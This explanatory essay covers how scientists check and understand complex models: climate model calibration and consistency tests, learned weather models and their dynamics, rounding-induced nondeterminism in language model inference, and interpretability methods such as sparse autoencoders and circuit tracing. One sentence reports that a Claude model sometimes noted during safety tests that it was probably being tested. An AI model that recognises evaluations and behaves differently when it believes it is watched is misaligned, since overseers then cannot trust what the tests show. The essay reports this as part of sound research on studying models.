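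The reply is more convincing for some methods of calibration than for others. A modeller who stops at the first good fit may have found two errors that cancel out. In history matching, which Balaji and colleagues recommend, researchers rule out the settings that give implausible results and keep all the rest, much as Prinz and her colleagues kept every lobster circuit that worked. They can then add further observations and rule out more. If no setting is left, the fault must lie in the formula, since no choice of numbers makes its results plausible. That helps with the difficulty that Frigg and Reiss conceded, of not knowing where in a simulation to look for an error. The researchers test the settings on fast statistical approximations of the model, because running the full model thousands of times would take too long. But early results suggest that even this method can leave cancelling errors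 in place when modellers couple the atmosphere to a slow-moving ocean.

### What an ensemble counts and what it explains

The atmosphere is chaotic, like Lorenz's three equations for convection, so a single forecast shows only one of many futures that fit today's measurements. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different states, and they usually also vary the numbers that govern small-scale processes. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs an ensemble of 50, which *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) uses as a benchmark for newer models.

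If 30 of the 50 forecasts produce a storm over Ireland on Friday, the forecaster can announce a 60 per cent chance of a storm. That is useful, but counting outcomes doesn't explain why the storm forms in some forecasts and not in others.

Sorting the ensemble's forecasts into stormy and calm ones can help to answer that too. If the jet stream, a band of fast wind high in the atmosphere, was unusually strong in 28 of the 30 stormy forecasts but in only 3 of the 20 calm ones, the strong jet may explain the storm. Something else might have caused both, so a researcher could strengthen only the jet in some of the calm forecasts and run them again to find out.

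In simulations of twentieth-century warming, scientists compare a group of runs with greenhouse gases to a group without them. They use groups because chaos makes the temperature vary differently in every run, so comparing one run of each kind would prove little. They look for a difference between the groups that is larger than the differences within them.

The number of models that agree can also overstate the evidence. Katzav and Parker cite an analysis which found that 24 climate models had so much in common that they behaved like only about eight independent ones. Agreement among 20 of those 24 is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among 20 independent models.

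Because of chaos, scientists can't say what the weather will be on a given day in 2060, but they can ask what kinds of weather will be common then and what would change the odds. Balaji and colleagues describe the weather as the path that the atmosphere follows and the climate as the set of states that such paths keep returning to.

Even the best ensemble can't extend weather forecasts indefinitely. In Lorenz's three equations, errors grow at a rate that doesn't depend on their size. If they double every day, making the initial error a thousand times smaller extends the forecast by about ten days, and doing so again adds another ten. In the real atmosphere, small errors grow faster than large ones because they affect small, fast motions. Suppose an error takes two days to spread from storms to weather systems twice as large, one day to spread from half the size of a storm to the full size,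 half a day for the step before that, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds four days, however small the initial error. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from the simpler chaos in Lorenz's equations.

### Finer grids

Modellers could try to do without the convection formulas that cause so much trouble. With boxes between one and five kilometres wide, a global model can represent individual thunderstorms at least roughly. Such a model is climate science's counterpart to the detailed brain simulation, and Balaji and colleagues compare the two directly.

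A 2022 review found that finer grids had solved only part of the problem. In a comparison over the South Atlantic, kilometre-scale models came closer than ordinary ones to the observed amounts of water vapour and heat escaping to space. But they disagreed with one another as much as the ordinary ones did about how much low cloud there was and how much sunlight it reflected. Simulating low clouds directly requires grid boxes at least ten times smaller. Some of the processes that form cloud droplets take place over thousandths of a millimetre, so models will have to approximate them with formulas on any foreseeable computer.

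The computing time they need also limits what people can learn from such models. Balaji and colleagues estimated that researchers need about a hundred simulations of a hundred years each to study how the climate responds to different influences. They thought that with kilometre-scale models, researchers might, optimistically, run ten simulations of ten years each. That is a hundredth of the simulated time, with far fewer chances to remove an ingredient and see what happens. A model that represents storms directly removes one important guess, but it may be harder to experiment on than the model it replaces.

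### Weather models learned from data

Since about 2022, forecasters have also had models built without writing down the laws of physics. Researchers train a neural network on about 40 years of past weather to take the state of the global atmosphere at one moment and predict its state usually 6 to 24 hours later. To forecast further ahead, they feed the prediction back in and repeat. The training data come from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, so the network still depends on physics indirectly.

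The results surprised many people. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned models now beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures. They also run tens of thousands of times faster, so a forecast that would take a physics-based model an hour takes less than a second. An earlier estimate suggested that forecasting from past weather alone would require about 10^30 years of records, but it assumed that forecasters would search those records for a day closely resembling today. A network instead learns a general rule for how the weather changes and can apply what happened in one region to another.

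Like the harbour's tide program, these models are trained only on past data, so it is not obvious whether they will work in conditions missing from that data.

*Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023) describes one way to check whether a learned model behaves like the real atmosphere. The researchers added a small, local disturbance to the atmosphere in Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, and tracked its effects. In a real atmosphere, waves carry such effects outwards at speeds set by physics. The researchers had expected the disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevented this. Hassanzadeh and colleagues count dynamical tests among the evidence that learned models have picked up parts of the atmosphere's real behaviour. They also report that these models perform poorly on extreme weather beyond anything in the record.

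The researchers who ran the 2023 tests found such experiments comparatively easy to set up, whereas any one of them would be a major undertaking with a modern physics-based model. Learned models may therefore be good for exploring ideas, much as digital twins are for neuroscientists, as long as someone checks the results by other means.

### The missing butterfly

Learned models fail a different test. When researchers made tiny changes to the starting state, the forecasts drifted apart, so the models are chaotic. But they lacked the real butterfly effect, in which the smallest changes grow faster than larger ones, as happens in physics-based models.

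Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to predict the weather backwards, from today to yesterday. Its predictions were useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days for a network that predicted the future. This is surprising because predicting backwards ought to be practically impossible, for the same reason that nobody can work out from a cup of white coffee where the milk went in.

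To find the cause, the researchers turned to a much simpler system, also devised by Lorenz. Its 8 slow variables represent large weather patterns, and its 256 fast ones represent small-scale motions. They trained twelve networks of the same design, six to predict the system forwards in time and six to predict it backwards. They otherwise varied only the time between snapshots and whether the training data included the fast variables.

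The networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, behaved like the learned weather models. They forecast well, could also predict backwards in time, and lacked the butterfly effect. In networks trained on the full data, small errors grew explosively and backward predictions diverged, as they should, but forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

Small, fast motions affect large weather patterns partly through their average effect, which a network can learn without representing the motions themselves. The network then avoids the errors that those motions would amplify. In the simple system, leaving out detail improved the forecasts but made the physics less accurate, because errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly in the network with the coarsest data than they really do.

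You can use this explanation to predict cases you haven't run. If it is right, a weather model trained on more frequent snapshots should show more of the butterfly effect and forecast less well. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this with Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. They ran each network alone. As the steps got shorter, something like the butterfly effect appeared, and the time over which forecasts were useful fell from 9.3 days to 2.

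That test is imperfect because the one-hour network has to run 24 times to forecast a single day, which gives its own small errors more chances to build up. The researchers also do not call what they saw the real butterfly effect, partly because the one-hour network produced too much variation at the smallest scales. The simple system is better evidence because they could add the fast variables to it without changing the step length.

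The researchers got the explanation from a system with only 264 variables. They could have experimented on Pangu-Weather, but they needed a simpler case in which they could control every ingredient. Held had said that people would need such cases to understand their most complicated models, although he was writing about models made of physical equations.

Chen and colleagues tested four newer learned models, which produce ensembles instead of single forecasts. Three are purely learned, and the fourth, NeuralGCM, is a hybrid that uses physical equations for the large-scale flow and a network for the rest. In all four, differences between forecasts spread from small patterns to large ones, as they should. NeuralGCM began with less than a tenth of the expected small-scale spread and did not catch up. The purely learned models started with about as much small-scale spread as the atmosphere allows,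 so this comparison couldn't show whether tiny errors would grow properly in them.

The learned models did worse at reproducing how energy moves between scales. High in the atmosphere, energy tends to pass from small eddies to larger ones. In the physics-based ensemble, the small scales had lost energy after four and a half days, as expected. In two of the purely learned models, GenCast and AIFS-ENS, the small scales gained energy instead, and in FourCastNet 3 they showed no clear loss. Among the learned models, only the hybrid showed roughly the right transfer, but it had too little energy at small scales. A forecaster looking at a single wind map might notice nothing wrong with the purely learned models, because their total energy at each scale looked realistic.

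Chen and colleagues used forecasts from a single starting date in June 2021, so other dates might give different results. They also compared the learned models mainly with another model. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that a learned model isn't wrong just because it disagrees with a physics-based one, which has faults of its own. Still, these findings show that a good forecast is little evidence that a model works the way the atmosphere does.

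### Looking inside

Researchers have also started to examine what happens inside these networks. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, studied GraphCast, a learned weather model from Google DeepMind. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents GraphCast's internal numbers as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many of the features made sense to a meteorologist, and one corresponded to tropical cyclones. When they altered that feature, the forecast changed in a physically consistent way.

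MacMillan and Ouellette changed GraphCast's cyclone feature and saw the forecast respond, which showed that the model uses it. This test matters more than the feature's label, because a feature that merely became active whenever there was a cyclone might be as misleading as the 6502's brightness-tuned transistors.

Later work has extended the search and found reasons for caution. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) surveys 3,589 features inside GraphCast and highlights four, using a score that penalises both misses and false alarms. It cites a study that found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. If so, a list of features may partly reflect the tool that produced it. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) argues that the standard method can also merge several physical mechanisms into one feature, and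 proposes a more flexible autoencoder. It adds that understanding of these models' inner workings has not kept up with their skill. Held made a similar point about physics-based models 21 years earlier.

The existence of a cyclone feature in GraphCast also does not explain how the model predicts a cyclone's path. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that researchers next trace how the features interact to produce a forecast. They reason that GraphCast must have found a simplified description of the atmosphere to be so fast and accurate, and they hope this description might include physical relationships nobody has discovered yet.

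## What do software and hardware add to the difficulty?

A climate scientist who follows Held's advice can remove the clouds, continents and water from a model. The simplified model is still a computer program, and some of its behaviour may come from the program rather than from the atmosphere it represents. In *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, Alvarado (2020) argues that equations change so much in becoming a working simulation that scientists have to judge the simulation's reliability separately from that of the equations.

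### One equation on its way to the machine

Suppose a steady wind carries a puff of smoke along a straight valley, and the smoke doesn't mix with the air around it. If s is the amount of smoke at a point and w is the wind speed, the law is:

- s′ = −w × (slope of s along the valley)

According to this law, the puff moves at the speed of the wind and keeps its shape for ever.

A computer can't store s at every point, so a programmer divides the valley into boxes, say 1 kilometre wide, and time into steps. If the wind blows at 10 metres a second and each step lasts 50 seconds, the air moves half a box per step. The natural rule is that each box passes half its smoke to the next one:

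- new s = s − ½ × (s − s in the box upwind)

Suppose one box holds 16 units of smoke. After one step, two boxes hold 8 units each. After two steps the amounts are 4, 8 and 4, and after four steps they are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. According to the law, all 16 units should by then be in a single box, two boxes downwind. The program has the centre of the puff in the right place but has spread the smoke over five kilometres. Someone who saw only the output would probably attribute the spread to turbulence, although neither the law nor the program contains any.

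Lengthening the time step to 200 seconds causes a larger error. The air then crosses two boxes per step, so the ½ in the rule becomes 2. The 16 units turn into −16 and 32, and then into 16, −64 and 64. The total is still 16, but the numbers keep growing and some of them are negative. This error is less dangerous than the smearing because it is obviously not real weather.

The programmer can prevent the explosion by changing the solver, the method that calculates the new values from the old ones. An implicit solver calculates the values in all the boxes together by solving simultaneous equations. It stays stable even when the steps are long, but it smears the puff even more. In large models it also usually works by improving a guess until the remaining error is below a tolerance that somebody has to choose.

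Tuned parameters also add to the difficulty. Many models of the atmosphere include artificial smoothing, which damps jagged patterns the size of a grid box before they can grow. The right amount of smoothing depends on the grid, so nobody can measure it in the real atmosphere. If modellers tune it until the simulated storms look realistic, the strength of those storms depends partly on the value they chose.

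A simulation has to be written as source code, and the programmer can make mistakes. For example, a program that always treats the grid box to the west as the upwind one works only while the wind blows from the west. Errors can also come from code the programmer didn't write. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, ran the same calculation with two standard software packages and uncovered coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. Neither package had given a warning, and both had produced plausible numbers.

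Finally, a compiler translates the source code into machine instructions. To make the program faster, it may rearrange the calculations in ways that would not change the result in exact arithmetic. Dividing the work among many processors can rearrange the calculations again.

### Why the order of a sum matters

In exact arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 and (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 both equal 1. In double precision, the usual number format for scientific work, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. The format keeps 53 binary digits of each number, or about 16 decimal digits. Around 10^16 it can represent only even whole numbers, so the computer rounds 10^16 + 1 down to 10^16 before subtracting. In the second expression the large numbers cancel first, so no rounding is needed.

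Less extreme numbers have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with eight numbers between −1 and 1 that add up to zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals, all within 10^−16 of zero.

Parallel computers split sums up, which changes the order of addition. Suppose a program adds 10^16, 1, −10^16 and 1. The exact total is 2. One processor working from left to right gets 1, because rounding removes the first 1 but not the second. If two processors take two numbers each, rounding removes both 1s and the total is 0, which is even less accurate. So the same program can give a different answer when it runs on more processors.

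The order of addition can even change between two runs on the same machine. If a hundred processors each add a number to a shared total as soon as they are ready, the order depends on which finish first. Programmers can avoid this by fixing the order in advance.

In most calculations, an error in the sixteenth digit is harmless, but chaos magnifies it. Repeatedly applying the rule 4x(1 − x) makes the error as large as the answer after about 53 steps. The rule can also be written as 4x − 4x², which is algebraically identical but produces different rounding errors. If two programs start from the same number and each uses one version, their results will agree at first but be unrelated after about sixty steps.

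### Lorenz's restart

Lorenz encountered this by accident in 1961, two years before he published his three equations. He was running a weather model with twelve variables and wanted to re-examine part of the output. To save time, he typed in a row of numbers from the middle of an old printout. About an hour later, the computer had simulated two months of weather that looked nothing like the original.

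He suspected a faulty vacuum tube. Before calling for repairs, he compared the two printouts. The new numbers matched the old ones at first, then began to differ in the last decimal place. The difference roughly doubled every four simulated days, until all resemblance disappeared in the second month. He had restarted the computer from its printed numbers, which were rounded to three decimal places, although it calculated with about six. Two months is about fifteen doublings, enough to multiply an error by more than 30,000.

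A broken part would more likely have caused a sudden jump, so the steady growth of the difference was good evidence that the hardware was working. The difference began with rounding in the printout, and the model's equations made it grow. Lorenz could have dismissed it as a computer problem and missed the most important thing he learned from his model.

### Checking that a new computer has not changed the climate

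The developers of a climate model face Lorenz's puzzle every time they change their equipment. The Community Earth System Model, from the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, had about 1.5 million lines of code in 2015 and over 2.5 million ten years later. Running the same version twice on the same machine with the same number of processors should produce output that matches to the last digit. A new machine or compiler changes the rounding, and soon the simulated weather is different everywhere. A bug would also change the weather, so different output alone doesn't show whether the cause is rounding or a bug.

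The developers used to deal with this by simulating about 400 years on the new machine, comparing the results with those from a trusted one, and asking a senior climate scientist to approve them. This was slow and depended heavily on one person's judgement. Baker, Hammerling and colleagues proposed a statistical test instead in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (2015).

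They ran the trusted version 151 times for one simulated year, changing only the starting temperatures, by random amounts of around 10^−14. For each run, they averaged each of 120 variables over the globe and the year. The spread of these averages across the runs shows how much difference chaos alone can make.

Many of these variables rise and fall together, so the researchers combined them into uncorrelated patterns and used the first 50. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025) explain in *The ensemble consistency test* that this helps because heavy rain and a cloudless sky may each be normal, but a model that produces both at once probably has something wrong with it.

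To check a new set-up, a developer runs it three times. A pattern fails a run if its value is more than two standard deviations from the trusted average. Two or three of the 50 patterns would fail any given run by chance, so the test rejects the set-up only if at least three patterns each fail at least two of the runs. This rule should reject a harmless set-up about once in 200 times.

Baker and colleagues tried the test on five changes that they expected to be harmless, such as a different compiler, and all five passed. They then changed eleven settings that climate scientists expected to alter the climate. Ten of these failed, with between 9 and 45 patterns out of range. The eleventh, a setting for horizontal smoothing, passed. It mostly affects small-scale behaviour and extremes, which barely show up in global averages.

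An early version of the test caught a real error. The model failed decisively on a supercomputer called Mira and passed on all the others. After a long investigation, the developers found that the simulated atmosphere's energy balance was wrong on Mira and traced this to a mistake in the code that generates random clouds. The mistake mattered only on computers that store the most significant byte of a number first, and Mira was the only such machine in the group.

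The test is less helpful in borderline cases. Three of nine later trials on other machines failed narrowly. The researchers repeated the test on two of those machines, including Mira, and got a mixture of passes and failures. They could not tell whether the cause was a small bug or natural variation.

By 2025 a faster version of the test needed only nine time steps, or four and a half simulated hours, instead of a year. Developers will probably rely on such tests more, since graphics processors make exact agreement even harder. But as Price-Broncucia and colleagues point out, a failure doesn't show which version of the model is right, and the new one may be an improvement. The test also compares the new version only with an earlier, trusted one, so it can't detect a mistake carried over from that version.

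### Algorithm, code and run

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, which help sort these problems. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data used.

The smearing of the smoke comes from the algorithm, and anyone who knows the rule can work it out by hand. The errors in the cosmology packages were in the code, so knowing the algorithm would not have revealed them. The order in which processors add their numbers depends on the particular run, as do the effects of cosmic rays, which can flip a stored digit from 0 to 1. Reading the software would not reveal these flips. Creel mentions telescopes on high-altitude balloons that need special circuits to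 resist and repair them.

In Creel's view, you can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. When Lorenz restarted his model, for example, he knew what the program did because he had written it, but the output baffled him until he realised what he had typed in. Finding a fault may still take more than one kind. The trouble on Mira came from a mistake in the code that had no effect on most machines, so someone who knew only the code could easily have missed it. Knowing only that the runs on Mira looked wrong would not have been enough to fix it.

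### Can anyone find the faulty module?

A climate model consists of modules for the atmosphere, ocean, sea ice and so on, which different groups write and revise over decades. When the modules don't work well together, programmers often add a kludge, a local fix that makes the model run but has no theoretical justification. In 2010 the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that this makes some climate models permanently opaque. According to Creel, they think that we would understand such a model if we could say how much each module contributes to its successes and failures, but that no method will ever let us do this.

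*Grounds for Trust* quotes Newman's claim that "well architected software is not epistemically opaque", because its modular structure helps developers find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates some opacity. Programmers deliberately hide the details of each part from people working on the others, so that nobody has to think about everything at once. Someone who uses a ready-made function to average temperatures doesn't need to know how it splits the sum among processors. That is usually helpful, but the way the sum is split can change the result.

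The developers of the Community Earth System Model replaced their sea-ice module with a new version that they believed would leave the climate unchanged. Tests of the module on its own had not revealed any problem with the way they planned to use it. In the full model, the new version failed the consistency test on every machine. On the main machine, 19 or 20 patterns were out of range, compared with at most one for the old module. When the developers investigated, they found and corrected several errors.

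This mostly supports Newman's view, because the developers had changed one module and so knew where to look. But testing modules separately had not been enough, and the errors would have been much harder to find if they had changed ten modules at once.

In another case, a new version of a compiler passed the test at one setting, but 38 of the 50 patterns failed when the developers told it to optimise the code more aggressively. They decided that searching such a large program for the cause would take too long, and that it was more productive not to use that compiler. *Finding the Root Causes of Statistical Inconsistency in Community Earth System Model* treats this kind of search as a research problem.

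Careless programming is unlikely to be the main explanation. Baker and colleagues cite a study that found climate models had better software quality than other open-source projects.

Lenhard and Winsberg have a stronger case when nothing is wrong with the code. Suppose a model's cloud module makes the planet 2 degrees too cold and its ocean module makes it 2 degrees too warm, so the temperature comes out right. If a team then replaces the cloud module with a perfect one, the model becomes 2 degrees too warm. The new module will get the blame, although it is the only correct one. Cleaner code wouldn't help, because both original modules did what their programmers intended.

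Scientists can sometimes find cancelling errors by checking each module against separate measurements, as they do for radiation in clear air. So the claim that no method could ever work seems too strong. But where scientists lack such measurements, as they often do for clouds, Lenhard and Winsberg may be right for a long time.

### Why a language model changes its answer

Rounding also affects language models, which are neural networks that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network scores every possible next token. Normally the program picks one of the likely tokens at random, but if a user sets a number called the temperature to 0, it always picks the one with the highest score. The same prompt should then always produce the same answer, but it often doesn't.

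Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place where Feynman was born. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The two options presumably had almost equal scores, so a rounding difference could change which one scored higher. After that, the model was continuing from different texts, and each later near-tie could split the answers again.

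A test contradicted the usual explanation, which was that processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. A graphics processor, which has many cores working at once, multiplied the same two tables of numbers again and again, and the result was the same every time, to the last digit. The software that runs language models normally doesn't let finishing times decide the order of a sum.

The cause turned out to be the number of other people using the server. To save time, a server processes many requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. The server therefore adds the numbers for your request in a different order when it is busy than when it is quiet, which can change your answer. The content of other people's requests doesn't affect it.

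The remedy is to split the sums the same way whatever the batch size. The hardest part was attention, the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens. Standard software might divide 1,000 items into four equal pieces one time and a different number of pieces another time. The researchers instead fixed the size of the pieces, so 1,000 items always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

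This makes the model slower. In a trial with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. The first version of the new software took 55 seconds, and a version with better code for attention took 42. The researchers had not tried much to make it fast, so the slowdown may shrink. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on the method.

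*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model's answer can also depend on the number and version of the graphics processors, so fixing the effect of batch size doesn't guarantee the same answer on different hardware. The problem is worst in models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, because a small rounding difference near the beginning can change the rest of the chain and sometimes produce a wrong answer instead of a right one.

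Rounding can affect training as well. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another uses their scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If the two programs round differently, the second adjusts a slightly different model from the one that generated the answers. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model without correcting for this mismatch, the model's reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the two programs produced identical numbers, and also when the researchers corrected for the mismatch with a standard method.

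### When an explanation can leave the machine out

You can leave a layer out of an explanation if replacing it makes no difference to what you want to explain. The consistency test checks this for compilers and machines. Changing the compiler doesn't usually change the model's average climate, so an explanation of its average rainfall doesn't need to mention the compiler. Few people would want an explanation of why it rained in the model on one particular afternoon in the fortieth year, but it would have to include every layer, down to the order in which numbers were added.

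The grid, the time step and the tuned parameters can shape the general pattern as well as the details, so it isn't safe to ignore them without checking. If you halved the width of the boxes and the length of the steps in the valley simulation, the smoke would spread less, which would not happen if real mixing were responsible for the spread. Errors in the code are harder to check for, because you may not know which part to replace. Until the developers found the mistake in the cloud code, anyone who explained Mira's climate by physics was in the same position as Starbuck with his two missing minus signs.

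What you can ignore also depends on the question. The horizontal smoothing passed the consistency test because it hardly affected the global averages, but it should be one of the first things to check if the model's heaviest rainstorms look wrong. All 1,000 answers about Feynman put his birth in New York, since Queens is part of the city. To explain that, you would look at the model's weights and training text, and could ignore the server. But to explain why eight of the answers left out Queens, you would have to know how many other requests the server was handling at the time.

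## Does access to every weight of a neural network amount to understanding it?

The weights of Qwen3-235B, the model that wrote about Feynman, are public. Anyone can download all 235 billion of them, but reading through them won't show why the model states that Feynman was born in New York, because no weight is labeled with its function.

### Weights and activations

A neural network consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, which in many networks turns negative totals into zero. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives 3 and 4 gets a total of 6 − 4 = 2, so it passes on 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the total is −2, so it passes on 0. These outputs are called activations. The weights stay the same after training, while the activations depend on the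 input.

Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate every activation for any input. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that researchers have a complete description of it after training. Yet Lillicrap and Kording report that neither they nor anyone they knew felt able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by referring to its weights. Kording had already reached a similar conclusion about a simulated microprocessor.

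### How a network differs from a simulation

Researchers can record everything in a trained network, change any part of it and run it again as often as they like, just as they can with a simulation. In one respect they are better off. A discovery about a simulated brain may be false of the real one. But if you want to explain the network itself, an exact copy of its weights and code is all there is to explain, and the problem of fidelity disappears. (It comes back for a learned weather model, which people use to represent the atmosphere.)

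A neural network has the disadvantage that nobody decided what its numbers stand for. A climate modeler knows that one variable is the temperature in one box over the Atlantic, because someone wrote the program that way. Humphreys called the lack of this knowledge in neural networks "representational opacity". Ratti (2026) explains the term in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. Most scientific models have local representations, in which each element of the model stands for some element of the target. A deep network has distributed representations, in which many neurons together represent one thing and also help represent others. These representations are also implicit, so you have to transform the numbers to find out what they refer to, and often nobody knows how.

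A network may gain from having each neuron respond to several unrelated concepts. Suppose it has four neurons and represents each concept by activating a different pair. There are six pairs, so four neurons can represent six concepts, and each neuron responds to three of them, perhaps bridges, Tuesdays and the letter Q. Someone who watched only one neuron would struggle to tell what it represents. The scheme works only if few concepts are present at once. If neurons 1 and 2 represent one concept and neurons 3 and 4 another, both concepts together activate all four neurons. Two other pairs of concepts do the same, so the activity doesn't show which pair is present. Researchers call this scheme superposition, and many think it is one reason why single neurons are hard to interpret.

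Humphreys was more pessimistic. He and Alvarado suggested that some of a network's representations might match no familiar concept and might even be permanently unknowable. Ratti gives an example from psychiatry. Psychiatrists who choose which brain scan measurements to give a network, such as the thickness of the cortex, know what each number means, but if the network derives its own measurements from the raw scan, they may not know what those measurements represent.

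Simulations and neural networks both need interpretation, so the difference between them is easy to exaggerate. No variable in a climate model stands for a hurricane, so meteorologists have to recognise one in the output. But they can start from wind and pressure, whereas even the lowest level of a network has no labels. This can make a network's mistakes hard to notice. For example, a network that sorts scans into cancer and no cancer may rely on a non-medical mark left in the image. A simulation would rely on such a mark only if a programmer had written that in.

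Ratti thinks Humphreys overstated the loss of human control. Cancer researchers can check a network's classification of tumours against clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing how the network produced it. People also choose the training data and decide, for instance, whether missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm. Both points are fair, but people can do all of this even if they don't know what the network has learned. Ratti accepts that biologists can't learn the mechanism of a cancer from a large network of this kind. He also warns that because such networks predict well and explain badly, biologists who adopt them may start to value prediction over mechanisms.

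### The easiest complex system to study

*Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) argues that a language model is a complex system, whose behaviour is hard to predict from its parts, but that it is far easier to study than a brain. Researchers can store its complete state at every step, and they know the exact rule that leads from one state to the next. They can repeat an experiment exactly, and they can change a weight and still have the original, while most changes to a human brain are unethical and irreversible. The model also responds to a given input in the same way whoever is watching. Many models produce only text or pictures, and people are good at noticing when these are slightly odd.

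Researchers have since made heavy use of their ability to record and alter a network's internal activity. A public program, *circuit-tracer*, traces which internal features contributed to an answer, and lets the user set a feature to any value and see how the answer changes. Neuronpedia, a website for this kind of research, hosts replications and extensions by people from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers can check another laboratory's result on a copy of the same network, which neuroscientists cannot do with a living brain.

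Exact repetition has been harder to achieve, because a model's answers can change when the server is busy. Researchers can still get it if they accept slower computation, as Holtzman and colleagues had already noted.

A network processes the same input the same way whether or not anyone is observing it, but this is less useful than it sounds because test inputs rarely match those in real use. Holtzman and colleagues warn that experimenters may leave "tells" in their prompts without noticing. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it was probably being tested.

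Most of these advantages also require the weights. If a company offers a model only through its servers, it can change the model without telling anyone, so an experiment may give a different result a month later. Outsiders can study open models, but they could not have done the best-known work on Claude, because Anthropic keeps the model's weights private.

Access to every weight would not be enough to understand a neural network. Holtzman and colleagues argue that even if every company published all its models tomorrow, researchers would still struggle to explain how ChatGPT writes a short story, because nobody can say in any detail how people write one either. So they want researchers to work out what models do before asking how they do it. Research on how models copy text supports this approach. In 2019 researchers noticed that language models often copied phrases from earlier in a text.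 Others then looked for the parts responsible and identified "induction heads", which find an earlier passage like the present one and make the model more likely to repeat what came next.

Knowledge of a model's behaviour may also last longer than knowledge of its internals. Researchers developed several ways to interpret an older kind of language model, but many became useless when it was replaced by the transformer, the design behind today's models. A description of copying behaviour would still apply. But behaviour itself needs explaining, and a list of behaviours does not show whether a model reached an answer by reasoning or from memory.

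### Tracing a circuit

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Language models consist mainly of attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic that translates the work of the MLP layers into something people can read.

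The researchers start by training a replacement model, a more readable stand-in for those layers. It has a huge number of units, called features, and the training keeps almost all of them at zero at any one time. It does this by making the sum of two quantities as small as possible:

- error = the squared difference between each layer's real output and the replacement's version, added up over all layers
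- penalty = λ × the sum, over all features, of tanh(c × the feature's strength)

The function tanh is 0 at 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features. The researchers choose λ and c. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the copy less accurate. Their largest replacement for a small model with 18 layers had 10 million features, of which 88 were active at a typical token. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024, had 30 million features, with 235 active.

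Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most. One feature may respond to mentions of Texas, and another may make the model more likely to name a capital city. Many features are much easier to label than neurons, but some features still respond to unrelated things.

The replacement for the small model chose the same next token as the original 50 per cent of the time. The test included only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the replacement would presumably do better on text that included the easy words. Still, errors in early layers affect later ones and add up.

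To study one prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement. They add whatever is missing from each layer's output and copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The corrected version then gives exactly the same answer as the original, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

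Researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features affected one another and the answer. If a feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to that feature. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links, so a program removes the parts that matter least. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to about a tenth and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes may remain, and people group the related ones by hand.

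Finally, the researchers test the graph by suppressing a group of features in the original model and checking whether the rest of the model changes as the graph predicts.

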